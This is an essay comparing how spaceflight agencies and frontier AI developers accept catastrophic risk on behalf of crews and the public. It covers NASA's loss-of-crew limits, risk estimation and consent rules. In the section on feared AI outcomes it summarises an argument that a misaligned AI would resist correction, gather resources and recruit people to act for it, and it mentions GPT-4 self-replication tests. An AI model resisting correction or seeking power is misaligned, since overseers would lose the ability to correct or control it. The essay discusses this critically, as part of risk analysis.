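# Who may accept catastrophic risk on others' behalf: spaceflight and frontier AI compared

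## What it means to accept a risk for someone else

Accepting a risk means deciding to go ahead with an activity even though a known risk remains. People do this for themselves when they cross a road. Space agencies, the regulators who license rocket launches, and the companies that build the most capable AI models also do it for other people, who may have had no say in the decision.

On April 1, 2026, four astronauts left for the Moon on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's Artemis programme. They had agreed to go, and nobody had told them it was safe. Paul Sean Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that anyone who calls such a flight safe does not understand the risks. Before the launch, one of the four, Victor Glover, had a difficult conversation with his daughters, which Dobrijevic (2026) describes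 in *Artemis II astronaut Victor Glover reveals his toughest challenge before moon mission* as one of the hardest parts of the journey.

On March 8, 2024, a piece of metal from the International Space Station tore through the roof and two floors of Alejandro Otero's home in Naples, Florida, and nearly hit his son. The family had not agreed to take that risk. NASA had expected the hardware to burn up completely in the atmosphere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA takes ownership of space junk that crashed into Florida home* (2024). The piece came from a jettisoned cargo pallet that had held batteries, some 5,800 pounds of hardware in all. It was a little smaller than a soda can when it hit the house, and Naples lay directly downrange, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

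If the more serious warnings about frontier AI are right, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) exposes people everywhere to risk when it releases a new model, including people who have never used the product and live under no flight path. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote about this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), just before OpenAI released its model GPT-5. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge that has begun to lift, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Häggström observes that OpenAI's chief executive had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a release might put at risk. Häggström admits that the analogy is loose, because the model's odds are unknown, unlike the taxi's,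 and a useful AI model offers the world far more than five minutes.

### Hazard, residual risk, ceiling

A hazard is a source of potential harm. For a crew returning from the Moon, one hazard is the heat of re-entry at around 40,000 kilometres per hour. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight, chunks of the capsule's heat shield broke away, and the Artemis II capsule already had a similar shield. NASA's engineers concluded that the shield had cracked because its material was not porous enough and gas had built up inside. They kept the Artemis II shield and chose a steeper path through the atmosphere, which avoids the kind of heating that caused the damage. Stahl reports that Hill, who led an independent review of the plan, expected to reject it but was persuaded.

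The steeper path was a precaution. The residual risk was whatever danger remained after this and every other planned precaution, and NASA accepted it by launching.

Residual risk is partly a matter of choice. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) defines risk acceptance as accepting the risk that remains after "available net-beneficial mitigations". A precaution can therefore be left out if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, although NASA also wants a finding that its managers have done everything practical to reduce a risk to safety. Somebody has to decide what counts as practical. For example, a new heat shield was possible in principle but would have meant more delay.

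A risk ceiling is the highest probability of a stated harm that the responsible body will allow. NASA calls this "risk tolerance" and illustrates it with an imaginary rocket whose engineers must be at least 90% confident that it is more than 99% reliable. In this example, the project's leaders would accept 98% reliability if the rocket could lift more than 100 tonnes instead of 90. Raising the ceiling in return for a larger benefit looks reasonable when only a rocket could be lost, but it needs more justification when someone else could die.

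### One person's risk and everyone's

A third party, such as Otero's son, is a person exposed to a risk who neither takes part in the activity nor agreed to the risk. A regulator can measure the danger to third parties in two ways. Individual risk is the probability that one particular person is harmed, and collective risk is the expected number of people harmed among everyone exposed. US launch law uses both, calling them "probability of casualty" and "expected casualty", where a casualty is a serious injury or a death. *Part 401—Organization and Definitions* (2026) defines these terms in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

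Suppose that a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death. The individual risk is 0.000001, which few of them would lose sleep over. The collective risk is

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 expected death.

A risk can be small enough for each person to ignore, yet spread over so many people that whoever imposes it should expect, on average, to kill one of them. Limiting only individual risk would let the expected number of deaths grow with the number of people exposed, while limiting only collective risk would allow someone to expose the few people who live close to the launch pad to a large danger.

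The single expected death is an average that quite different situations can produce. If the million risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, about a 37% chance that exactly one person dies, and about a 26% chance that two or more die, nearly always a handful. If the risk instead comes from a single event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all million people, almost certainly nobody dies, but each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as in the first case. Falling debris is closer to the first case, since one fragment hits one house. The disasters that people fear from AI are closer to the second, and a ceiling written only in expected deaths would apply equally to both.

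Häggström does the same multiplication for the whole planet. A one-in-a-million chance that a model kills all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number seriously but does not rest the case on it, because decision theorists still dispute whether multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss makes sense.

Any such figure also needs a unit, such as risk per launch or risk per year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, currently allows SpaceX up to 25 launches a year of its Starship rocket from Boca Chica, Texas, according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). If a neighbour of the site faced a one-in-a-million risk at each launch (an invented figure), the risk over a year of 25 launches would be about 25 in a million. AI developers also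 release many models, so a risk that looks small for one release adds up.

### What people fear from frontier AI

Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large-scale harm, from many deaths to human extinction. Warnings about frontier AI cover that whole range.

Attacks that people carry out with a model's help fall toward the lower end. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how this works for cybercrime. A moderately equipped gang uses AI to collect the email addresses of small firms, write malicious software and compose convincing messages that trick staff into giving the gang access. Each step then takes less skill and time, so the gang attacks and succeeds more often. The victims in that example lose money, but the same saving of effort could be catastrophic in an attack on a power grid or a hospital network. People similarly fear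 that a model could coach a novice through biological weapons work that now takes an expert, which would put a deadly pathogen within reach of many more people.

Loss of human control is the most extreme of the feared outcomes, and it requires no human attacker. Häggström's argument begins with the claim that machines can come to exceed people in the abilities that matter for gaining power, and that this may happen soon. Unless developers manage to give such a machine the goals they intend, it may pursue others. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so the machine would have a reason to resist correction. Even without a body, it could persuade or hire people to act for it. Häggström regards the timing as the part most open to reasonable debate. The probability is hard to estimate because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, there are no relevant historical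 data on loss of control.

More than a billion people use AI. Even more, possibly everyone, are exposed to these dangers, because an epidemic would also spread to people who have never used AI.

### Four questions about one decision

A decision to launch a spacecraft or release an AI model combines four judgements that are useful to separate: how much risk is allowed, how to estimate the risk and check it against that limit, who among the people exposed agreed to it, and who had the authority to approve the decision.

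Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. Glover's willingness to fly did not make the heat shield stronger. The estimate was wrong in Naples, where NASA expected nothing to reach the ground and something did. Someone could also impose a tiny, carefully measured risk without having the right to do so.

US practice already treats the questions separately, at least on paper. For returning spacecraft, the regulations in the eCFR cap the expected number of casualties among the general public at one in ten thousand. The cap does not address consent, which is covered by another rule, the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*. That rule provides for informed consent from the people on board, meaning voluntary agreement by someone who understands the risk and is free to refuse. For the general public, it provides for "an acceptable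 level of safety" instead. People near Boca Chica had until November 30, 2026 to comment on the scope of the FAA's environmental study of SpaceX's plans for more launches, but commenting gives them no veto. NASA gives the authority to accept each risk to one accountable individual, not a committee, and its Administrator consents on behalf of the general public.

The answers are less settled for AI. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger added safeguards, as a stand-in for the probability of harm. The companies often don't state explicitly how the separate risks add up or how large a total risk would be acceptable.

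### Accepting a risk without naming it

A company that never states the highest risk it will accept still accepts a risk for other people each time it releases a model. Each release carries some chance of disaster, whether or not anyone has estimated it, and the people exposed bear that chance. Suppose the developer's own staff put it between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. If the company goes ahead, either its managers find one in 1,000 tolerable, or they are betting that the true chance is lower, or they have not thought about it. The danger to everyone else is the same in each case. A limit announced beforehand would set the point at which the company has to stop, though it would not reduce the danger itself.

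By NASA's definition, risk acceptance "can be deliberate or not". A NASA manager can accept a risk unintentionally by deciding not to investigate it beyond a first rough look. A manager who waives a safety requirement, or cancels a test that the project had promised, may also have accepted a safety risk, however the decision is labelled. NASA asks for the same justification for such a decision as for openly accepting the risk.

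OpenAI at least knew it was accepting a risk when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The company had considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of this. OpenAI added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", as Häggström recounts, and released the model anyway. Nothing terrible followed, but that is weak evidence that the risk was small, since even a decision with a one-in-ten chance of disaster usually turns out fine.

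A developer may argue that withholding a model also has downsides, or that rivals already offer the same abilities. These can be good, perhaps even decisive, reasons for accepting a risk, but someone has still accepted it.

### Where the comparison is weak

Astronauts volunteer, and they train for years beside the people who will decide whether they fly. Nobody exposed to a frontier model is in a similar position, except perhaps the companies' own staff. The rest are more like the public under a rocket's path. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) argues that the FAA accepted a risk on behalf of airline passengers when it allowed SpaceX to test Starship over busy airspace. Two of the rockets then exploded within three months. One jet that had to change course was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a designated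 debris zone to reach an airport. The comparison with AI is still imperfect, because controllers can close airspace for an hour, whereas there is no equivalent area to clear before an AI release.

Space agencies are also sometimes less open than a comparison with AI companies might suggest. Before Artemis II, NASA officials declined to put a number on the risk to the crew (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). The FAA gave ProPublica's reporters a heavily redacted report on one of the Starship explosions and refused to release information that would show where the debris fell (Vogell and Philip, 2026, *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*).

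## How NASA sets a ceiling on the risk to its crews

NASA limits the risk to its astronauts by setting a maximum probability of "loss of crew", its term for the death or permanent disability of one or more people aboard a spacecraft. It has set such limits for flights to the International Space Station and for landings on the Moon. NASA settled on the present system in 2010 and 2011, after its safety advisers repeatedly asked how safe was safe enough.

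### Three levels of risk

In 2006 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group that Congress created to advise NASA, reviewed how managers decided a space shuttle was ready to launch. NASA knew of 569 hazards that could cause a catastrophe. Discussion before the latest launch had centred on two of them, and nobody had estimated the overall chance of a catastrophe. *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011) reproduces the panel's complaint. Managers could judge each hazard acceptable on its own and still launch with a total risk they would have refused if anyone had added it up.

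By 2009 NASA had also changed its rules for designing crewed spacecraft. The old rules specified how to make a vehicle safe, mainly by duplicating equipment so that a backup could take over from a failed part. The new rules let engineers choose their own mix of precautions, provided the vehicle was safe enough. The panel liked this freedom but thought it would work only if everyone agreed on what "sufficiently safe" meant, and NASA had left each programme to decide that. The panel asked NASA to state the acceptable risk for each type of flight and how confident engineers had to be of staying within it.

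NASA responded with three levels of risk, listed in the panel's *Annual Report for 2010* (2011). For a 210-day mission to the space station, the highest risk NASA would tolerate was 1 in 150. Designers had to meet a stricter requirement of 1 in 270, which left some margin in case a vehicle turned out worse than planned. NASA hoped to reach its long-term goal of 1 in 750 by improving the vehicle as the agency gained experience.

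The panel understood that a programme would normally face cancellation if its risk exceeded 1 in 150. A NASA memo of May 2011 called only for a review of whether to terminate the programme. A vehicle with a risk between 1 in 150 and 1 in 750 could fly, but the programme had to keep making it safer. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that early versions of a spacecraft are usually too dangerous to fly indefinitely, and that engineers find and fix faults as flights accumulate. NASA's rules did not specify how quickly the risk had to fall.

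Managers who met the number still had to do everything practical to reduce the risk further. Dezfuli and colleagues call it "ethically problematic" to settle for a level of safety that engineers could easily improve. If a capsule meets the requirement with a calculated risk of 1 in 300, and a cheap valve would reduce that to 1 in 400, NASA's policy is to fit the valve.

The panel approved of having three levels but found the numbers too lax. The shuttle was a 30-year-old design with no escape system for a failed launch, so the panel had expected its successors to improve on it by more than this. It asked NASA to reconsider the figures and to justify in writing whichever ones it chose.

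The requirement for missions to the space station had also loosened over time, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270, which allows almost four times as much risk. According to Federal News Network, the panel later warned two years in a row that the maximum acceptable risk to crews was growing, a pattern it called "accretion of risk". The older figure may have been unrealistic. Bergin (2017), in *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks*, recalls that the managers of Ares I, an earlier NASA rocket project, claimed 1 in 1,000 and then revised it to 1 in hundreds. Still, a limit that moves toward whatever designers can deliver puts less pressure on them to reduce risk.

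### Dividing up 1 in 270

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry its astronauts to the space station. The blog 1517 quotes the requirements that NASA had drawn up for such flights. The average estimate of the risk could be no higher than 1 in 1,000 for the ascent, 1 in 1,000 for the return through the atmosphere, and 1 in 270 for the whole 210-day mission. What remains is the allowance for the time in orbit:

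1/270 − 1/1,000 − 1/1,000 ≈ 0.0037 − 0.0020 = 0.0017, or about 1 in 590.

More than half of the permitted risk falls during ascent and return, which together take a small part of one day. The rest, spread evenly over 210 days, comes to about 1 in 120,000 per day. Subtracting the ascent and return risk from the total is slightly inexact, because a crew lost during ascent doesn't face the later risks, but the difference is tiny at odds like these.

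The time in orbit still matters a great deal, because the capsule that will take the crew home stays docked to the station for months, where a fleck of natural rock or man-made debris can damage it. The panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018) names such damage and the parachutes as the two main sources of risk for both companies' vehicles.

The same report explains a second limit, 1 in 200, which NASA applied to the companies' vehicles alone. Operational measures, such as inspecting a docked capsule for damage, had to remove about a quarter of that risk to bring the mission down to 1 in 270. In March 2026 NASA's Inspector General, who audits the agency from within, listed 1 in 200 as the figure for a 210-day commercial crew mission. This matches the limit for the vehicles alone, so it doesn't necessarily mean that NASA had relaxed its requirement again.

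NASA's staff disagreed about how the figures related to each other. In *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found four approaches to the same kind of mission. The approaches differed in the limit, in whether inspections counted, and in which model of orbital debris the engineers used. NASA had updated the debris model in 2014, after setting the requirement, and the new version made any given limit harder to meet.

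| Who would check | Limit | Debris model | Inspections and similar measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | Updated | Counted |
| Commercial crew programme office | 1 in 270 | Older | Not counted |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | Updated for SpaceX, older for Boeing | Not counted |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | Not counted |

GAO pointed out that this could produce odd results. The programme office might find that neither company met 1 in 270 while the agency's review found that both met 1 in 150. Boeing might even pass at 1 in 270 and fail the looser limit of 1 in 150, because the two checks used different debris models. The panel's explanation does not match the table, since the panel counted inspections toward the 1 in 270 and the programme office did not. NASA officials admitted that the figures were "confusing", according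 to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays* (2018). They said that the programme had to meet 1 in 270.

In 2017 the panel expected both companies to miss the combined limit for ascent and return and to struggle with the 1 in 200. But NASA documented that Boeing had met its contract requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020, according to GAO. NASA certified SpaceX's vehicle later in 2020. Boeing's was still waiting for its certification review in August 2025, partly because of technical problems on its first crewed flight the year before. GAO had also asked NASA to record what it learned from using loss of crew as a limit, but NASA had not done so by then.

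### The limits for landing on the Moon

NASA tolerates far more risk on a Moon landing. The Inspector General's 2026 report on the Artemis landers gives a loss-of-crew threshold of 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. The difference leaves about 1 in 120 for the rest of the mission, including the launch and the return to Earth.

These figures are limits, and the real risk could be lower or higher. Some news coverage, including *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, instead presented them as the Inspector General's estimates of the risk. Both figures apply to landings, so neither was a limit for Artemis II, which was to fly around the Moon without landing.

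A limit of 1 in 30 is nine times looser than the 1 in 270 for the space station. If NASA flew ten landing missions at that limit, it would have about a 29% chance of losing at least one crew. The Inspector General puts the risk of the Apollo missions at 1 in 10, so Artemis crews would still be safer than Apollo crews were if their vehicles met the limit.

Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) shows some of the reasons for the looser limit. SpaceX's lander needs perhaps 10 to 20 tanker flights to fill it with propellant in orbit, which nobody has attempted on that scale. Slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Astronauts would ride an elevator about 115 feet up the side of the SpaceX lander to get back inside. There was no other way in if it jammed, though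 NASA and SpaceX were working on one. NASA would also be unable to rescue a stranded crew. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* (2026) found gaps in NASA's analysis of how a crew might survive an emergency.

### How engineers estimate the risk

NASA's engineers check a spacecraft against a risk limit using a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that could cause it. They use this method because a new capsule has never flown, and no spacecraft has flown often enough for them to estimate the risk by counting accidents, as an airline can do with engine failures over millions of flights.

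Engineers begin by writing out accident sequences, which are chains of events that end with the loss of the crew. In one sequence for a docked capsule, debris hits the heat shield, the damage goes undetected in the inspection, and hot gas burns through the damaged spot while the crew is returning to Earth.

They next estimate the probability of each event in the chain, assuming the earlier ones have happened. For a part with a long history, they can use its record. For other parts, they have to rely on tests, models or experience with similar equipment. If a sequence clearly adds very little to the total risk, they may just use a figure that is certain to be too high.

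Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a damaging hit over 210 days is 1 in 100, that the inspection misses half of such damage, and that one in five damaged capsules burns through. The probability of the whole sequence is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The engineers then add up the sequences. If parachute failures contribute 1 in 2,000 and everything else contributes 1 in 500, the total is

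0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.002 = 0.0035, or about 1 in 286,

which just meets a limit of 1 in 270. Without the inspection, the debris sequence doubles to 0.002 and the total rises to about 1 in 222. That would still meet a limit of 1 in 200 but fail one of 1 in 270. The capsule is the same in both calculations, so a limit means little unless NASA also fixes the assumptions behind the estimate.

Every input is uncertain, so the last step is to work out how uncertain the total is. Engineers give each input a range of plausible values and carry those ranges through the calculation to get a range for the loss-of-crew probability. NASA compares the average of that range with its limit.

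The range around a risk estimate can be very wide. Bergin reported that in 2017 a member of the safety panel described a calculation that put the overall risk at 1 in 300 but could vary between 1 in 140 and 1 in 1,200. All three of NASA's levels for space station missions fall inside that range, so the same vehicle could be too dangerous for NASA to tolerate or already safer than its long-term goal.

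Even that range covers only the sequences somebody thought to include and understood properly. In 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's boosters and caused the shuttle's fuel tank to rupture. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Dezfuli and colleagues cite both as examples of underappreciated interactions. Testing parts separately tends not to reveal such interactions, and testing complete spacecraft in real flight conditions is too expensive to do often.

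### How good the estimates have been

Before the Challenger disaster, shuttle managers believed and testified that the chance of an accident was 1 in 100,000 (Jones, 2021, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*). At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. A probabilistic risk assessment after the disaster put the chance at roughly 1 in 100. Years later, NASA reassessed the early flights in hindsight and concluded that their risk had been about 1 in 10, or 10,000 times the managers' figure.

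Even at 1 in 10 per flight, ten flights in a row would all succeed about 35% of the time.

Other published figures for the shuttle differ from these mostly because they measure different things. Spaceflight Now gives an "actual" risk of 1 in 70, which fits the whole programme's record of two crews lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* (Foust, 2017) gives 1 in 90 for the shuttle at its retirement in 2011, after three decades of improvements. So the risk probably started near 1 in 10, fell as NASA fixed problems, and ended near 1 in 90. The Inspector General's report that managers "thought they were operating at a 1 in 100" level most likely refers to what they believed after Challenger, when the new assessment had replaced the old figure of 1 in 100,000.

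During Apollo, by contrast, estimates of the risk were very high. Jones quotes one that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon. A NASA assessment put the chance of success at under 5%. NASA's Administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the agency from making such assessments. In an interview decades later, which 1517 quotes, John Young, who commanded a Moon landing in 1972, recalled that his wife had learned of an analysis putting the chance of survival on future missions as low as 20%. He said that George Low, then NASA's deputy director, "never let anybody see those numbers".

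Nobody died on an Apollo spaceflight, although three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. Nine Apollo missions carried people to the Moon. If each crew's chance of survival had been 10%, the odds of all nine returning would have been one in a billion, so the most pessimistic estimate cannot have been right for the spacecraft that flew. It may have been more accurate for earlier designs, because Jones describes an intense effort to make Apollo safer after the fire. The Inspector General's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk fits what happened better, since nine missions at that risk would all return safely about 39% of the time.

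Jones blames the Administrator's decision for what followed. Apollo's success seemed to prove that NASA could do without numerical estimates, so the shuttle's designers did not calculate the risk of leaving out a launch escape system or of placing the crew beside the boosters. Jones thinks this made disaster likely long before NASA decided to launch Challenger in cold weather. An estimate might not have changed the design, because the designers were also under pressure to cut costs. But without one, nobody could weigh the savings against the danger to the crew.

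### Why NASA gave no figure for Artemis II

At a press conference on March 12, 2026, reporters repeatedly asked what the risk to the Artemis II crew was. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," said Lori Glaze, who led NASA's exploration programmes. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said there was too little data. The Space Launch System, the rocket that would carry the crew, had flown only once, more than three years earlier.

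As a rough comparison, Honeycutt said that new rockets have succeeded on about half of their first flights, and that a crewed programme that launches regularly might see about 1 failure in 50 on its second or third launch. Honeycutt thought Artemis II was probably somewhere in between. These odds were for the mission going as planned, and a mission can fail without killing anyone. The Orion capsule, for example, has an escape system that can pull the crew away from a failing rocket.

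Honeycutt also doubted that anyone at NASA understood what loss-of-crew figures meant in practice. In the agency's models, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the greatest danger, yet the two accidents that killed shuttle crews both began during launch. Honeycutt worried that "we can fool ourselves sometimes". The shuttle's history is a fair reason to distrust the models, but it does not prove them wrong. Orion has a launch escape system, which the shuttle lacked, so it would make sense for launch to account for a smaller share of the risk.

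Wattles (2026) points out in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that NASA shared this kind of number during the shuttle era. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, it also gave a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion capsule. It had even less data then, because the rocket had never flown. Scarce data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless NASA had come to regret the earlier figure.

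The refusal was also hard to reconcile with the safety panel's 2010 request that NASA explain its risk levels to everyone concerned, in terms that people could compare with other risks. NASA could have published a range and listed what the calculation left out. A range as wide as the one from 2017 might have alarmed people or looked useless, but it would have shown them how little the agency knew. Without either an estimate or a stated limit for the flight, nobody outside NASA could check whether the risk was within bounds.

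### When the estimate is weak

These estimates are so uncertain that meeting a ceiling cannot prove that a spacecraft is safe. NASA's design rules require engineers to meet the numerical limit "with a specified degree of certainty", but add that calculated values are not enough to show that a system is safe. NASA also looks at test results, quality checks and the precautions against each known hazard.

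The ceiling has been more useful for improving designs. Both Boeing and SpaceX added shielding against debris because their calculated risk was too high. They also strengthened the heat protection and ran extra parachute tests, according to Lisa Colloredo, then the commercial crew programme's deputy manager, quoted by SpaceNews in 2017. Donald McErlean of the safety panel said that the companies had made their vehicles "considerably safer than they might have been without such an incentive", as Foust reported. The engineers could make these improvements without an accurate estimate of the total risk, because they only had to know which dangers were largest and whether a change reduced them. An error that affects two designs equally matters less when comparing them.

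The incentive can also mislead designers. Bill Gerstenmaier, who then ran NASA's human spaceflight programmes, warned in 2017 that "blindly" pursuing a loss-of-crew number could make a vehicle less safe. Adding a backup system lowers the calculated risk because two things must fail instead of one. But it also makes the vehicle more complicated, which may lead to failures the calculation leaves out.

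Dezfuli and colleagues suggest allowing for unknown dangers by setting part of the permitted risk aside. NASA's look back at the shuttle found that, at first, the risk from unknown or underappreciated causes was at least three times the risk that engineers had properly accounted for. Suppose that the same were true of a new capsule with a calculated risk of exactly 1 in 270. Its real risk would be at least

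4 × 1/270 ≈ 1 in 68,

which is more than double the 1 in 150 that NASA is prepared to tolerate. To keep the real risk within 1 in 150, the calculated part would have to be no more than 1 in 600. NASA could then reduce the reserve as the capsule flew and its hidden faults came to light. The factor of three comes from one unusually complicated vehicle, so it may be too large for a simple capsule, and in 2014 NASA was still studying how to set the reserve. Leaving it out, however, amounts to assuming that engineers have thought of everything.

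If the calculated risk exceeds the requirement, NASA can still fly by granting a waiver. McErlean expected that NASA might have to grant one for Boeing or SpaceX, and wanted officials to set out the alternatives and consequences before the appropriate people signed it.

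## Who consents and who signs when NASA accepts a risk

Before NASA accepts the risk of a flight, engineers, safety officials and managers must agree to it, as well as the astronauts. If the flight endangers people who have not volunteered, such as residents under its path, an official can consent on their behalf.

### Four approvals

From 2008 to 2022, NASA's *Policy for Safety and Mission Success* (2008) required four approvals before the agency could accept a residual risk to human safety. Formal objections could go up the hierarchy as far as NASA's Administrator, who made the final decision.

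A technical authority had to agree that the case for accepting the risk was sound. Technical authorities are NASA officials for engineering, safety, and health who are independent of a project's management. NASA's slide deck *Technical Authority Process* justifies the arrangement with the two shuttle disasters. In 1986 managers launched Challenger despite concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold. In 2003 they declined to obtain pictures of Columbia in orbit that might have revealed the damage to its wing. The slides present both as cases in which pressure to keep flying drew attention away from safety. A manager responsible for the schedule would find that pressure hard to resist.

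The safety office had to rule that the risk was acceptable at all, which is a separate question from whether the engineering analysis was correct. Engineers might analyse a cracked valve correctly, for example, and find a danger so great that nobody at NASA had the authority to accept it. The agency's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance was responsible for deciding whether a hazard exceeded that limit.

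The person in danger had to volunteer, and someone in their supervisory chain had to consent. The manager responsible for the programme or operation then had to formally accept the risk.

NASA explained that it required a supervisor's consent as well as the volunteer's because people facing a risk "might be reluctant to decline taking inappropriate risk". A test pilot who has waited ten years for a flight may agree to almost anything, and so may an astronaut who doesn't want to let down the rest of the crew. The supervisor could refuse for them, so that they didn't have to admit to any doubts, but could not volunteer them without their agreement.

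This protection depends on the supervisor being less eager for the flight than the astronaut is. If the supervisor's career also depends on the launch, the second signature adds little protection.

### Who consents for whom

The director of the NASA centre that employed a spaceflight crew gave management's consent to the risks they faced, wherever the danger arose. NASA's astronauts work at Johnson Space Center in Houston, so Johnson's director had this power. During a flight it could pass to the spacecraft's commander. Centre directors also consented on behalf of everyone on their sites, including contractors and visitors.

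The Administrator was the "official Agency spokesperson to consent" for the general public, with two exceptions. A centre director consented to risks at or near the centre, and the commander of a launch range consented to risks from the range's operations. If NASA lacked the authority to accept a risk, the Administrator had to seek approval from outside the agency. For instance, a launch carrying a large amount of nuclear material can need the President's authorisation.

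People under a flight path do not choose the Administrator as their spokesperson. The President appoints the Administrator and the Senate confirms the choice, so voters have an indirect say, but the Administrator also runs the agency that wants to launch. Officials can also consent only to risks that someone has noticed. NASA expected the battery pallet that damaged the Oteros' house in Naples to burn up completely, so officials may have seen no risk that needed consent.

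### What changed in 2022

NASA (2022) replaced this policy with a shorter one of the same name, which remains in force until July 2027 unless the agency changes it sooner.

| | 2008 policy | 2022 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Person taking the risk | Had to volunteer formally | May refuse work that seems too dangerous |
| Supervisor | Had to consent as well | May stop work that seems too dangerous for staff |
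| Risk to crews | Managers accepted it, with the four approvals | The Administrator also approves the acceptable level |
| Risk to the public | An official consented | An official consents, unless meeting a standard already counts as consent |

The Administrator's new role is probably the clearest improvement. The head of the relevant headquarters division proposes a limit on acceptable risk to a crew, and the Administrator approves it, so someone at the top is answerable for the limit as well as for the decision to fly. Managers must also support their claim that the risk is within that limit with explicit assumptions and objective evidence. Technical authorities then check the evidence and whether the manager is senior enough to accept the risk.

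The new policy strengthened employees' right to refuse work. Under the old policy, they could stop work they believed was unsafe and ask a qualified person to analyse it. They can now refuse any work that exposes them to a risk of death or serious injury "they deem unacceptable". This matters for astronauts because a flight to the Moon can be as safe as anyone knows how to make it and still be more dangerous than a particular astronaut is willing to accept.

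The policy no longer requires formal consent. Someone who may refuse but says nothing can end up taking a risk without having agreed to it, which the 2008 wording ruled out. Other NASA rules may still require a crew's formal consent, and NASA has given no sign of flying anyone unwillingly, so the change may matter little in practice.

The change for the public is larger. If an activity complies with the applicable standard, such as a limit on the danger from falling debris, nobody has to consent on behalf of the people below. An agency that carries out thousands of mildly hazardous activities could hardly have an official consider each one. But this means that whoever drafts the standard decides what the public would agree to, perhaps years before the launch.

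### Whether an astronaut's consent is valid

Valid consent requires competence, understanding and the freedom to refuse. Astronauts are clearly competent. They understand their spacecraft better than almost any patient understands an operation, though they can't know more than the engineers do. Artemis II managers did not trust their own risk estimates, so the crew could not have learned reliable odds from them.

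When NASA began to plan missions lasting years, it had to consider how much risk a crew's consent could justify, because radiation and other hazards on these missions could exceed its health standards. It turned to the Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine), which advises the US government on health. In *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), the institute's committee rejected both loosening the standards and writing a more permissive set for these missions. It concluded that NASA could ethically do no more than grant an exception for a particular mission.

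To qualify for an exception, a mission had to be urgent and exceptionally valuable to society, with benefits that many people would share. NASA had to show why other ways of reaching the same goals would be inadequate. Astronauts had to know about the risks and the unknowns before agreeing, and NASA had to provide them with health care for the rest of their lives.

The committee based this on six principles: avoiding harm, doing good, keeping a favourable balance of risk and benefit, respecting autonomy, fairness, and fidelity, which here means standing by people who took risks for everyone else. It also said that NASA should first decide whether missions that do not meet the health standards are ever acceptable, then whether a specific mission is, and only then which astronauts may go. An individual's consent matters mainly in the last of these decisions, so a crew's eagerness cannot justify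 a mission that NASA should not have approved.

An astronaut is free to decline but gives up a lot by doing so. The seat goes to a colleague who wants it, and the astronaut may wonder whether another offer will come. This gives the astronaut a reason not to look too hard for problems, which is the weakness the supervisor's consent was supposed to correct. It isn't coercion, because nobody threatens to take away something the astronaut was owed.

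The wording of the 2022 policy also leaves a gap, because it gives the right of refusal to employees. Three of the Artemis II astronauts worked for NASA, but Jeremy Hansen worked for the Canadian Space Agency, so his freedom to refuse presumably rested on other arrangements.

### Paying passengers

When a tourist buys a seat on a private spacecraft, by contrast, US law relies almost entirely on the passenger's own informed consent.

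The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006, text current to August 2026) sets the conditions. Before a company takes a passenger's money or agrees to fly someone free, it must explain the risks in writing, in language a person with no technical training can readily follow. It must list each known hazard that could cause death or serious injury and say that there are also unknown hazards. It must give the safety record of its own vehicle and of all others that have carried people. It must also state that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

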